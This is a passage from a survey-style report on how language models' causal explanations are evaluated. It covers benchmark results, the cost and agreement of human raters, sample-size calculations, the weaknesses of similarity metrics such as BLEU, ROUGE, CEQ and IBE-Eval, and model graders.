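This method improves the explanation itself, because the rules can't add a cause that isn't in the equations. But if the equations are wrong, so is the explanation. Zečević and colleagues also compared these explanations with people's causal judgements in everyday domains. That comparison can show whether the explanations match people's intuitions, but not whether the equations are true. Someone still has to supply the equations, which is feasible for a well-studied machine but much harder for a bankruptcy.

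### Analysing data before explaining

When data are available, a language model could estimate a causal effect before explaining it. *CauSciBench* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues) tests whether models can do this analysis, using more than 300 questions from published research, textbooks and simulated studies. The model receives a question, a dataset and a description of the data, and has to choose a statistical method and the right variables, write the code and interpret the result.

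One question is how education affects earnings. Factors missing from the data, such as ambition, could confound a simple comparison of wages. The published study instead relied on whether people lived in a county with a four-year college. A nearby college makes further study easier, and the method assumes that it doesn't affect wages in any other way. The study estimated that each extra year of education raises wages by roughly 14%.

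Models often miss this kind of problem. GPT-5-mini's average score for choosing the right method was about 82 out of 100 on the textbook and simulated questions, but only 54 on real studies. Of the four OpenAI models compared on the real studies, o3 scored highest, at 64.6. All four identified the outcome correctly more than 90% of the time, but they chose the right control variables only about half the time. Models often defaulted to ordinary regression, which can leave confounding if the data lack the right controls.

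Acharya and colleagues report scores for the method, the variables and the estimated effect. They don't compare explanations written with and without the analysis, so they haven't measured whether it improves them. Even a correct estimate would show only how much education raises wages, not why it does. *InterveneBench* (2026) also criticises the benchmark for supplying the data in advance and not requiring models to work out the study's assumptions.

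### Long chains, several causes and hidden factors

Models that pick the right cause may still fail to recognise a wrong causal chain. In *CausalityCheck*, GPT-5 answered 99.5% of the original questions correctly, but its accuracy was 49.3%, about what guessing would give, when it had to judge whether a given chain of causes was valid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 59.5% on that task and Grok 4 76.8%.

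The near-perfect scores probably reflect memory in part, since the questions came from published news. The low scores also need caution, because some of the chains may be ambiguous. Language models, including GPT-5, wrote the false chains, though graduate students checked the items. Most models, from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5, scored close to 50%, and we would expect stronger models to do clearly better if the task measured only causal reasoning.

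Finding causal relations in longer, messier text is also hard. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2026) reports an average F1 score of only 0.535 for the best model tested, where 1 means finding every relation and adding no false ones.

When an event has several causes, an explanation should also show which ones mattered most. A construction project may run late because of a design change, bad weather and a missing delivery, and listing all three doesn't tell the manager what to fix. The survey by Zhao and colleagues reports that models including versions of GPT, Claude and DeepSeek did well on simple causal questions about short texts, but much worse when they had to rate how strongly one event contributed to another. The yes/no tests behind most of the remedies can't detect this weakness, because they count minor and major causes the same way.

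Hidden factors are harder still, because the text may not mention them and the model has to use general knowledge to suggest what might be missing. Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024) found in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?* that the models of that time were poor at this. They asked models which variables could cause confounding in the Coronary Drug Project, a study of heart patients for which experts had already published lists of these variables. The models were only slightly more likely to pick the experts' variables than the others, although their training data included text about the experts' choices. The models' answers also changed with the order of the options.

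## What does human grading cost, and how reliable is it?

Researchers tested most remedies for causal over-attribution on yes/no answers, which a program can mark for almost nothing. Free-text explanations need human graders. In recent studies, each judgement cost between about 25 cents and 3 dollars, and it takes thousands of judgements to tell two good models apart. The graders also often disagree.

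### Running an evaluation

The choice of which explanations to grade affects what an evaluation's result means. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), people judged a model's explanations of why a law did or didn't apply to a case. The work was so slow that they covered only a small subset, all from cases the model had predicted correctly. This makes sense for studying explanations on their own, but a lawyer using the system would also read its explanations of wrong predictions.

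Raters then need written criteria. Ho and colleagues gave their three undergraduates five:

- Correctness: the explanation is complete and satisfying.
- Concision: it contains everything necessary and nothing extra.
- Fluency: the writing has no mechanical mistakes.
- Validity: the explanation is logical and has no untrue conclusions, even if it fails to explain the effect.
- Preference: the rater prefers the model's explanation, prefers the reference, or has no preference.

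The validity rate used elsewhere corresponds to their correctness criterion, not to their validity criterion.

The wording of criteria affects how people grade. GPT-2 passed on concision 88% of the time and GPT-3 only 68%, although just 10% of GPT-2's explanations were correct. Strictly, an explanation that leaves out something essential should fail on concision too, but the undergraduates seem to have looked only for extra material. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a set of legal and financial questions, guarded against this by allowing only one requirement per criterion.

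Asking graders which explanation they prefer is useful when they accept most explanations. The undergraduates preferred the reference to GPT-3's explanation 58% of the time and preferred GPT-3's only 8% of the time, so some of the GPT-3 explanations they accepted were probably worse than the reference.

When several raters judge each explanation, researchers also need a rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose three raters judge 100 explanations. All three accept 60, exactly two accept 15, exactly one accepts 10, and nobody accepts the other 15. The validity rate is 75% by majority vote, 73% if we average the individual verdicts, and 60% if we require all three to accept. Studies that use different rules can therefore report quite different rates from identical judgements.

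Some raters are also stricter than others. Brassard (2025), in *Diagnostic Evaluation of LLMs’ Commonsense Reasoning Abilities*, had five people rate each of 3,500 explanations of everyday matters. The raters' average scores ranged from 2.66 to 3.72 out of 5. If strict raters get most of one model's explanations, that model will look worse than it is, so every rater should see the same mix of models. For an earlier dataset, COPA-SSE, Brassard also checked raters' consistency by having them rate one explanation twice, and discarded the ratings of anyone whose two scores differed by more than one star.

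### How many explanations to rate

GPT-4's 85% on e-CARE came from 100 explanations and the references' 89.5% from 200. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary from sample to sample, is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100 + 0.895 × 0.105 / 200) ≈ 0.042.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 8 points, well above the observed difference of 4.5.

The estimate of roughly 700 explanations per model for telling 85% from 90% comes from a similar formula:

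(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05² ≈ 680 explanations per model.

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Comparing two models with three raters per explanation would require about 4,100 judgements. Detecting a 2.5-point difference instead of a 5-point one would require about 3,000 explanations per model.

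It helps to give both models the same cause-effect pairs. Suppose one model fails on 15% of the pairs, the other fails on 10%, and both fail on the same 7%. The comparison then depends only on the 11% where exactly one model fails, and about 340 pairs are enough to detect the difference.

It can also be cheaper to compare two models by rating more explanations once each, rather than having several raters judge each explanation. Suppose each rater misjudges 10% of explanations, independently of the others. With one rater per explanation, true rates of 85% and 90% would appear as 78% and 82%, and the study would need about 1,570 judgements per model. A majority vote among three raters would reduce the error to about 3%, but the study would still need about 875 explanations, or 2,600 judgements, per model. Some explanations still need several raters, because otherwise nobody would know how often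 the raters are wrong.

### Time and money

In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians at $25 an hour and timed them as they judged 300 answers to patients' questions. Other doctors had written a third of the answers, and GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B had written the rest. Three physicians judged whether each answer was correct, relevant and clear about risks.

The physicians sometimes rated an answer as a whole (coarse rating) and sometimes rated up to six of its sentences one at a time (fine-grained rating). Coarse rating took an average of 239 seconds per answer, which works out at $1.66, and fine-grained rating took 460 seconds, or $3.19.

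Other studies paid less per judgement. *RAVEL* (2026) paid writing experts $10 to score nine texts. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) spent about $1,000 on 3,000 judgements by lay raters, who earned $15 an hour. Brassard paid $0.25 per task, or roughly $20 an hour, which suggests that each task covered a single explanation.

At these rates, the 4,100 judgements would cost:

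| Raters and task | Source | Per judgement | 4,100 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay raters, eight questions about an explanation | Brassard | $0.25 | $1,000 |
| Lay raters, plausibility of an everyday answer | Palta and colleagues | $0.33 | $1,400 |
| Writing experts, one text | *RAVEL* | $1.11 | $4,600 |
| Physicians, whole answer | Bologna and colleagues | $1.66 | $6,800 |
| Physicians, sentence by sentence | Bologna and colleagues | $3.19 | $13,100 |

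These estimates are low, partly because they leave out the work of writing guidelines and finding good raters. Brassard tested 700 people to choose 28. Bologna and colleagues recruited through a freelance website, and many doctors would charge far more than $25 an hour. Even coarse rating would take one physician about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Evaluating a new model would add at least half as many hours.

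Writing reference explanations costs money as well. Brassard spent $8,651 on COPA-SSE's 9,747 short explanations and their ratings, or about 89 cents per explanation.

Bologna and colleagues suggest rating only three sentences per answer, so that fine-grained rating takes about as long as coarse rating. Scores from three sentences had a correlation above 0.8 with scores from all six, but because the three sentences are among the six, we would expect a correlation of about 0.7 even if the ratings of different sentences were unrelated. A better argument for the shortcut is that with three sentences, the physicians' correctness scores already varied less from rater to rater than with coarse rating.

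### Agreement among experts

Whether fine-grained rating improved agreement depended on what the physicians were judging:

| Agreement (Randolph's kappa) | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

A physician can usually check a medical claim by reading one sentence, but needs the rest of the answer to judge whether the sentence is relevant. Agreement about risks was low whether the physicians graded single sentences or whole answers, probably because they had to decide what an answer should have mentioned.

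A sensible design would have graders check each sentence of a causal explanation for truth, then judge once whether the whole explanation connects the cause to the effect. Rating sentences such as "The fire heated the block" one at a time would not reveal a missing step.

In PRBench, two experts judged whether responses from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each criterion on 101 legal and financial tasks. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.589, which would mean agreeing on roughly 79% of the criteria if responses met about half of them. This is modest, given that Akyürek and colleagues wanted criteria on which most readers would agree. Independent experts who reviewed the criteria endorsed 93.9% of them. It seems easier to agree on what a good answer should contain than on whether a particular answer contains it, although endorsing someone else's criterion is also easier than writing one.

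The physicians' 0.90 doesn't show that doctors agree more than lawyers do, because the two studies used different versions of kappa. Cohen's version estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each verdict. Randolph's assumes that raters guessing at random would use all the verdicts equally often. Suppose two raters each accept 95 of 100 explanations and agree on 92. Cohen's kappa is 0.16 and Randolph's is 0.84. When nearly every explanation is good, careful raters can get a low Cohen's kappa, and Randolph's can be high even if the raters were careless. The paper on statute prediction reports its Cohen's kappa of 0.31 with a warning that the statistic can mislead. Reporting the raw counts would let readers calculate either version.

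### When more than one rating is defensible

Raters can also disagree because the question has no single right answer. Asked whether "The fire heated the block" is a valid explanation of Tom's burn, a careful rater might say yes, because any adult can fill in the rest, or no, because it leaves out the conduction. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term rating indeterminacy for cases like this, where the same rater would consider more than one rating reasonable.

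Most studies make raters choose one answer even when more than one is defensible, which can make agreement figures misleading. Suppose two raters judge 100 explanations. They agree on 60 clear cases, and both think either verdict is defensible for the other 40. With these same opinions, they will agree on about 80 explanations in total if each tosses a coin for the 40, on 60 if one always accepts doubtful explanations and the other always rejects them, and on all 100 if both always accept them.

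More raters wouldn't solve this. If 70% of raters answer yes, perhaps 70% think only yes is right and 30% think only no is right, or perhaps everyone thinks both are defensible and most lean towards yes. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish between such possibilities unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers fit.

The simplest remedy is to give that instruction. A study could, for instance, add the option "incomplete" and tell raters to use it when an explanation is true and relevant but leaves out a step that a twelve-year-old would need. If the instructions can't cover every case, Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to tick every rating they find acceptable. For example, 90% of raters might tick "valid" for an explanation and 40% might also tick "invalid". A hospital could reject any explanation that many raters mark as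 invalid, while a quiz website might accept it.

This also affects which model grader researchers choose, because they usually pick the one that agrees best with people. On a task about toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small second from last when the comparison used forced-choice ratings. When the comparison allowed for several acceptable ratings, Mistral Small matched people's decisions best. Across 11 tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual method could select a grader that performed as much as 31% worse than the one their method selected.

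However, they simulated people's full sets of acceptable ratings from existing forced choices, under a range of assumptions, so the 31% shows how bad the problem can get rather than how bad it usually is. None of the 11 tasks was about causal explanations. Ticking every acceptable rating may take more thought and so cost more, but a small set of items with both kinds of rating may be enough. In the simulations, 100 such items worked almost as well as the full information.

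*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) likewise recommends that studies that score a model's explanation by how closely it matches a person's should allow for several valid explanations and have subject experts check the measure.

### Do lay raters reward plausibility?

Lay raters are much cheaper than experts, but they may accept explanations that are convincing but wrong. Palta and colleagues tested how easily arguments sway people on 100 everyday multiple-choice questions. For each question, people rated the right answer and one wrong answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). GPT-4o wrote an argument for each of these answers without adding new evidence about the situation.

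When raters saw no arguments, they scored right answers 1.76 points higher than wrong ones on one set of questions and 1.94 points higher on the other. When they saw an argument for each answer, the gaps shrank to 1.03 and 1.05. Wrong answers scored nearly half a point higher than before. Right answers scored somewhat lower, possibly because arguing for something obvious made people doubt it. The raters were judging answers, not explanations, but the result suggests that a fluent argument makes it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones, even on subjects people know well.

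Explanations of product recommendations give more direct evidence. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), the type of explanation that people rated highest gave details about the user's preferences and the system's workings that could not have been factually correct. It scored only slightly higher than the next few types. Longer explanations also tended to get higher ratings (correlation 0.46).

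In Brassard's data, the amount of new information was the best predictor of an explanation's overall score. It had 58% of the predictive importance in a statistical model of the scores, compared with 20% for whether the stated facts were true. But 84% of the explanations were factual, so factuality had less chance to affect the scores. The raters also agreed rather poorly on factuality. Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works with more than two raters, was 0.40 for factuality and 0.87 for which answer the explanation supported.

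Experts may favour longer answers too. When the physicians rated whole answers for correctness, they gave other doctors' answers an average of 0.78 out of 1 and GPT-4's 0.92. When they rated single sentences, the scores were 0.99 for the doctors and 0.98 for GPT-4. The doctors' answers were shorter, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that the physicians mistook length for substance. They may instead have marked the short answers down for leaving things out, which they couldn't do when rating single sentences.

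Experts seem to agree with each other more than lay people do. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional-support replies, two experts agreed with kappas of 0.80 and 0.69 on how far a reply soothed the person or reframed the problem. Lay raters scored 0.27 and 0.26 on a different measure of agreement. The gap is large, though the two measures aren't directly comparable.

Lay raters do reject some fluent explanations, though. In Ho and colleagues' study, undergraduates failed a third of the fluent explanations that GPT-3 wrote when given the cause. They had clear criteria and, for the preference question, a reference to compare each explanation with. Raters without either may accept more bad explanations.

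None of these studies had lay people and experts judge the same causal explanations, so we can't tell from them how many false ones a lay rater would accept. Researchers can measure this for their own raters by mixing in explanations they know to be wrong, such as the claim that copper stores more heat than other metals. Forty of these with three raters each would add 120 judgements, costing about $30 at Brassard's rate or $200 at the rate for physicians rating whole answers. If a majority of raters accepted 6 of the 40, the estimated false-positive rate would be 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 29%. The planted mistakes would have to be as subtle as the ones models really make, or the test would overstate the raters' accuracy.

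## Can a formula score an explanation?

A formula costs almost nothing to run and, unlike a human rater, always gives the same explanation the same score. Most formulas measure how closely an explanation resembles a reference, while others measure signs of quality in the explanation itself. Some can rank models that write in a similar style, but none can yet reliably determine whether a single explanation is correct.

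### Counting shared words

Three formulas for comparing a text with a reference are especially common:

- BLEU measures how many of the explanation's words and short phrases also appear in the reference, with a penalty for texts that are too short.
- ROUGE measures roughly the reverse, how many of the reference's words or phrases also appear in the explanation.
- BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, then measures how close each word is to its nearest match in the other text.

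In Tom's case, the reference is "Copper is a good thermal conductor." The irrelevant explanation "Copper is a good electrical conductor" shares five of its six words with the reference, three of its five two-word phrases, two of its four three-word phrases and one of its three four-word phrases. The standard version of BLEU multiplies these shares and takes the fourth root:

(5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3)^(1/4) ≈ 0.54, or 54 out of 100.

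A much better explanation is "Copper is a good thermal conductor, so heat from the fire quickly travels through the block to his fingers and burns them." It contains the whole reference, but the other 16 words lower its BLEU score to only 21. ROUGE ranks the two explanations correctly, because the long one contains all six words of the reference and the irrelevant one contains five. But both formulas give zero to another correct explanation, "Heat passes quickly through the metal to his hand."

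Du and colleagues compared the formulas' scores for individual e-CARE explanations with human verdicts and found a correlation of 0.032 for BLEU and 0.021 for ROUGE. They don't give the number of explanations, but their p-values imply about 100, so the true correlations could be as high as about 0.2. Even a correlation of 0.2 would be of little use for deciding which explanations to trust.

Gao and colleagues later calculated the same kinds of scores for newer models. The table combines their results with those of Du and colleagues, who scored GPT-2 and a set of human explanations:

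| Source of the explanations | BLEU | ROUGE | Validity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 32.0 | 31.5 | 20% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned to answer questions as well | 34.8 | 34.2 | 26.5% |
| LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned | 40.3 | 37.1 | 63% |
| FLAN-T5 11B, fine-tuned | 38.5 | 42.8 | 66% |
| text-davinci-003 | 10.6 | 37.5 | 83% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 7.3 | 40.3 | 82% |
| GPT-4 | 6.5 | 39.8 | 85% |
| People | 35.5 | 33.5 | 89.5% |

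GPT-4's explanations scored 6.5 on BLEU and human-written ones scored 35.5, although raters accepted nearly as many of GPT-4's as of the human-written ones. GPT-2 scored five times as high as GPT-4. Gao and colleagues attribute GPT-4's low score to the length of its explanations. ROUGE doesn't penalise length in the same way, but human-written explanations score lower on it than those of every model except the first GPT-2. The two studies may have used different versions of ROUGE, so small differences between their scores mean little.

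Both metrics work better on the four fine-tuned models. ROUGE ranks them in the same order as the raters did, and BLEU only swaps LLaMA and FLAN-T5, which are three points apart in validity. These models had all learned to write in the style of the references, so differences in style didn't distort the comparison. An average ROUGE score could therefore be of some use to a developer comparing two versions of one fine-tuned model, even though the score of any single explanation carries almost no information.

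BERTScore can recognise synonyms, which should help, but it barely separated GPT-2 from GPT-3 when Ho and colleagues used it on WikiWhy. GPT-2 scored 0.773 and GPT-3 scored 0.792, although raters accepted 10% of GPT-2's explanations and 48% of GPT-3's. (GPT-3 reached 66% when it always chose the most likely next word, but its BERTScore comes from a more random setting.)

### Matching ideas instead of words

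Ho and colleagues also designed a formula that compares explanations idea by idea. It treats each sentence as one idea, calculates BERTScore between each of the model's sentences and each reference sentence, and uses a threshold of 0.64 to decide which pairs match.

In one WikiWhy item, the use of coal power in Turkey leads to the loss of 1.4 million working days in 2019. Shortened to two sentences, the reference explanation might read:

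1. Burning coal pollutes the air.
2. Polluted air makes people too ill to work.

Suppose that a model writes "Dirty air leaves people too sick to work. Coal fires make the air dirty." If both sentences pass the threshold, the unordered version of the formula gives full marks. Precision, the share of the model's sentences that match, is 2/2, and so is recall, the share of the reference's sentences that the model covered. The final score, F1, combines the two:

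F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 1.

If the model added a third sentence about Turkey's size, precision would fall to 2/3 and F1 to 0.8.

The ordered version finds the longest sequence of matches that appear in the same order in both texts, ignoring gaps. Here the model gave the steps in reverse, so only one match counts, and precision, recall and F1 are all 1/2. Scoring order makes sense for a chain of events, but some WikiWhy explanations are sets of separate facts, where the order doesn't matter. Only 36% of the references have two or more steps anyway. Neither version tests whether the sentences are true. A sentence that swaps cause and effect uses nearly the same words as the correct one, so it could easily pass the threshold.

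For GPT-3, the unordered score followed the human verdicts well. It was 0.366 when GPT-3 received the cause, 0.231 when a search program found the answer first, and 0.094 when GPT-3 had only the question. Raters accepted 66%, 39% and 14% of the explanations, respectively. But GPT-2, which received the cause and had trained on WikiWhy, scored 0.220, more than double GPT-3's score with only the question. Raters accepted only 10% of GPT-2's explanations. The cause gave GPT-2 the subject of its explanation, and many sentences match if they are about the right subject and in the right style.

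### Why people's similarity ratings did better

Ho and colleagues had three undergraduates look at pairs of explanations, one from a model and one from the reference set. For each pair, the students answered yes or no to whether the model's explanation was similar to the reference and whether it was correct. Their answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.82. This result is not directly comparable with the near-zero results on e-CARE, because here people judged the similarity.

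The ordered formula had a correlation of only 0.35 with the students' similarity ratings, and the other versions did worse. Even the 0.35 may be slightly inflated, because Ho and colleagues used these correlations to help choose the formula's settings.

The published results include no correlation between the formula and correctness. If the formula is related to correctness only through similarity, we would expect a correlation of about 0.35 × 0.82 ≈ 0.29. Without that assumption, the two published figures allow any correlation from about −0.25 to 0.82. So the published 0.82 is not evidence that an automatic similarity score can replace a human judgement of correctness.

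It does suggest that references are useful to someone who understands them. A student can see that "Heat passes quickly through the metal" and "Copper is a good thermal conductor" make much the same point. The 0.82 is probably somewhat too high, though, since the same students answered both questions with the reference in front of them. Someone who has just decided that an explanation resembles the reference is likely to call it correct, and may underrate a correct explanation that differs from the reference.

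### Scoring without a reference

Du and colleagues proposed the causal explanation quality (CEQ) score, which needs no reference. The idea is that a good explanation should make the link between cause and effect easier to see. Let cs(C, E) be an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how strongly cause C is linked to effect E. If C really causes E, the ideal value is 1, but the estimate will usually be lower. A good explanation X should raise it, so the score is the size of the rise:

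CEQ = cs(C, E|X) − cs(C, E).

To find the strength with the explanation, the formula joins the explanation's text to the cause, then to the effect, and keeps the higher result:

cs(C, E|X) = max[cs(C + X, E), cs(C, E + X)].

The strength itself comes from counting words. The formula pairs every word w in the cause with every word v in the effect, adds up the strengths of these pairs, and divides by the total number of words in the two texts. The strength of one pair is

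cs(w, v) = Count(w, v) / (Count(w) × Count(v)^0.66).

Count(w, v) is how often the two words occur together as cause and effect in a large collection of text. Dividing by how often each word occurs stops words from scoring highly just because they are common. The exponent of 0.66 weakens this correction for the effect word, since a full correction would favour very rare words. The method comes from earlier work on causal reasoning. *Commonsense Causal Reasoning between Short Texts* (Luo, 2017) provides data for it from Bing web pages. Each entry in the data has a cause word, an effect word and a frequency.

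To see what can go wrong, reduce Tom's case to two cause words, "copper" and "fire", and two effect words, "fingers" and "burnt". Suppose that the strength is 0.4 for "fire" and "burnt", 0.5 for "heat" and "burnt", and zero for every other pair. These numbers are invented. Without an explanation, the causal strength is 0.4 / 4 = 0.10. Joining each of these explanations to the cause then gives:

- "Copper conducts heat": (0.4 + 0.5) / 7 ≈ 0.129, so CEQ is about 0.029.
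- "Copper blocks heat": also 0.029, because the formula only sees that "heat" goes with "burnt".
- "Copper, fire", which merely repeats the cause: (0.4 + 0.4) / 6 ≈ 0.133, so CEQ is about 0.033.

The false explanation scores the same as the true one, and repeating the cause scores higher than either. The last result doesn't depend on the numbers I picked. If the formula counts repeated words each time they occur, repeating the cause doubles the sum of the strengths but less than doubles the number of words, so it raises the score of any pair whose causal strength is above zero. This is a serious flaw, because restating the cause and effect was one of GPT-3's most common mistakes on WikiWhy.

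Du and colleagues' examples include a false explanation with a high score. A man had an infection with gram-positive bacteria, and his doctor raised the level of lysozyme in his body. The reference explanation is that lysozyme destroys the cell walls of bacteria. GPT-2 wrote that lysozyme is a chemical that the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* produces to kill bacteria. The source is wrong, since people make their own lysozyme, for example in tears. The explanation still scored 0.193, well above the average of 0.144 for human explanations, presumably because words like "bacteria" and "kill" are strongly linked to infection and treatment.

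CEQ correlated better with human verdicts than BLEU and ROUGE did overall, at 0.247. That correlation is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.013), but the score accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the verdicts. With about 100 explanations, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.42, so even the advantage over BLEU is uncertain. The average CEQ scores are also hard to interpret, because Du and colleagues give GPT-2's as 0.105 in one table and 0.035 in another, with identical BLEU, ROUGE and human results in both.

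### Logic, simplicity and hedging

Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024) tried a more elaborate approach, IBE-Eval, in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*. Philosophers use "inference to the best explanation" to mean choosing between rival explanations by comparing their merits, such as simplicity. IBE-Eval measures four such merits in explanations that a model writes as a series of if-then steps.

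In their example, someone blows into a balloon and the balloon expands. The model explains that if someone blows into a balloon, it can inflate, and if it inflates, it can expand. The scoring works as follows:

1. Consistency: GPT-3.5 translates the steps into Prolog, a programming language for logic, and a solver checks whether the effect follows from the cause. Here it does, so the score is 1. Otherwise it would be 0.
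2. Parsimony, or simplicity: The solver counts the rules that the proof needs, which is two here. A second measure counts the nouns in the explanation that are not in the cause or effect. Bringing in air pressure, for example, would add two nouns.
3. Coherence: A small language model rates how well each "then" follows from its "if", and IBE-Eval averages the ratings.
4. Uncertainty: Another small model looks for hedging, such as "may" or "probably", which counts against the explanation.

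A simple regression, fitted on a small set of examples, combines these measures into one score.

To test the method, Dalal and colleagues used two-option questions from COPA and e-CARE. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models wrote an explanation for each option, including the wrong one, and IBE-Eval had to pick the explanation of the right option. Across the three models and two datasets, the results were:

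| Method of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Consistency alone | 51–55% |
| Number of rules alone | 53–67% |
| Number of new nouns alone | 57–67% |
| Coherence alone | 56–66% |
| Uncertainty alone | 56–70% |
| IBE-Eval, all measures together | 70–77% |
| GPT-3.5 as grader | 43–63% |
| People | 90–100% |

Consistency was nearly useless because the models could construct a valid proof for the wrong option about as often as for the right one. An explanation that Tom's fingers burnt because copper conducts electricity could also pass the consistency test, if its first step was that holding copper in a fire makes a current flow. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that IBE-Eval does not check facts.

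Hedging was the best single clue to the correct answer on COPA. The models used more cautious language when defending the less likely option, so IBE-Eval partly measures the model's uncertainty. That helps when the model favors the correct answer, but it won't catch a wrong answer that the model defends without hedging.

The simplicity measures can favor poor explanations. A bare restatement of the cause and effect needs only one rule and no new nouns, so it looks ideal. This did little harm in the experiment because only about 2% of the explanations were restatements, but that share may have been low because the prompt told the models to reason step by step. An explanation that fails the logic check gets a proof length of zero, which also looks simple, and the regression has to correct for that.

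IBE-Eval's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with human judgement, compared with 0.31 for GPT-3.5 as a grader. This is the best result for any of the formulas here, but it comes from 100 pairs of explanations rated by two of the paper's authors, who agreed fairly well with each other (kappa 0.68).

IBE-Eval's result also comes from an easier test than the correlations for BLEU and CEQ. IBE-Eval had to choose between an explanation of a right answer and an explanation of a wrong one, but an explanation of the right answer can still be bad, such as "The balloon expanded because blowing makes rubber heavier." A method that compares two explanations is much less useful to someone who has only one and wants to know whether to believe it.

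IBE-Eval finds the right option less often than the model does when asked directly. With GPT-3.5's explanations, IBE-Eval reached 77% on COPA and 74% on e-CARE. When Gao and colleagues had gpt-3.5-turbo answer the multiple-choice questions, it got 96% and 79%. The samples were different, but the gap on COPA is large. GPT-3.5 probably did so badly as a grader partly because it saw only the two explanations and not the question. But people also saw only the explanations, and they still picked the right one at least 90% of the time.

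### Six measures on X-ray reports

A study of medical reports offers a direct comparison between similarity formulas and model graders. Cho and Choi (2025), in *Evaluating Causal Explanation in Medical Reports with LLM-Based and Human-Aligned Metrics*, used explanations of chest X-ray findings that competing teams had submitted to a shared task. They compared six measures:

- BERTScore.
- Cosine similarity, which turns each whole text into one list of numbers and compares the lists.
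- BioSentVec, which does the same with a model trained on medical text.
- GPT-White, a GPT grader with a detailed rubric.
- GPT-Black, a GPT grader that adds points for sound causal reasoning and subtracts them for errors.
- An assessment by people with experience of evaluating clinical reports.

Both GPT graders saw the reference report as well as the one they were grading. Cho and Choi conclude that GPT-Black was best at identifying sound causal explanations and that GPT-White agreed well with the experts, while the similarity formulas often did not. Their data don't support this. The sample is only five systems on one task and three on the other, and on the first task the scores were:

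| System | BERTScore | Cosine | BioSentVec | GPT-White | GPT-Black | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.281 | 0.570 | 0.785 | 0.696 | 0.715 | 0.689 |
| B | 0.236 | 0.522 | 0.770 | 0.691 | 0.713 | 0.694 |
| C | 0.256 | 0.541 | 0.766 | 0.680 | 0.700 | 0.690 |
| D | 0.259 | 0.538 | 0.767 | 0.683 | 0.696 | 0.682 |
| E | 0.179 | 0.571 | 0.765 | 0.633 | 0.689 | 0.694 |

The experts put system E joint first, and both GPT graders put it last. System A came first with both graders but fourth with the experts. From these figures, the correlation with the experts' scores is about −0.4 for GPT-White and 0.1 for GPT-Black. Five systems are too few to make either correlation reliable, especially as the experts' highest and lowest scores differ by only 0.012.

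On the second task, the experts ranked the three systems A, C, B. Cosine similarity and BioSentVec gave the same order, while both GPT graders gave A, B, C. This doesn't show that the similarity formulas are better, because the experts' scores for B and C were almost equal (0.780 and 0.783), and a random ranking of three systems matches a given order one time in six.

Cho and Choi's main argument for GPT-Black is that it separated the systems most clearly, with a gap of 0.136 between the best and worst on the second task. But a wide gap is only useful if the scores are right. Cho and Choi acknowledge that they had few expert reviewers and didn't measure how well the reviewers agreed.

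The way the organisers chose reports for expert review makes the comparison harder still. *NTCIR-18 Hidden-RAD Overview* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) says that experts on the first task scored only 18 of the 40 submissions, drawn from the top five on each automatic measure. The experts therefore never saw work from systems that did badly on all the formulas, even if a doctor might have rated it highly.

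The references have weaknesses too. Doctors answered questions about each X-ray, and GPT-4 turned their answers into reports, so a model may get a high similarity score partly because it writes like GPT-4. Some references also explain the wrong thing. In one example, uneven lung zones suggest an uneven distribution of air around the lung, "further confirming the presence of pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung). This describes how a doctor might recognise a collapsed lung, not what made it collapse, and no similarity measure can correct for that.

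The next round of the task, Hidden-RAD2, depends less on free text. In one part, systems predict structured annotations that radiologists have validated, which should be easier to score automatically than a paragraph. In the other, they find and correct factual or logical errors in medical explanations written by AI.

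## Can a model grade an explanation without a reference answer?

Without a reference, the better model graders reject most explanations that contain a false statement. They are worse at rejecting explanations that are true but irrelevant or incomplete, and some models grade no better than chance. A good reference usually makes grading more accurate, but a wrong one can make it less accurate than having no reference.

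### How a model grader works

Unlike a formula, a model grader can draw on general knowledge, so it can recognise a correct explanation in unfamiliar words. For Tom's burnt fingers, its prompt would contain the cause, the effect, one explanation and a short rubric such as this:

- Score 2 if the explanation is true and shows how the cause leads to the effect.
- Score 1 if it is true and relevant but leaves out a step that a twelve-year-old would need.
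- Score 0 if it is false or irrelevant.

The model replies with a number, sometimes after a few sentences of reasoning, and a program records the number. A careful grader should return these scores:

| Explanation | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copper is a good thermal conductor. | 2 | True, and explains how the heat reached his hand |
| The fire heated the block. | 1 | True, but leaves out the conduction |
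| Copper stores more heat, gram for gram, than other metals. | 0 | False |
| Copper is a good electrical conductor. | 0 | True, but no current flows |

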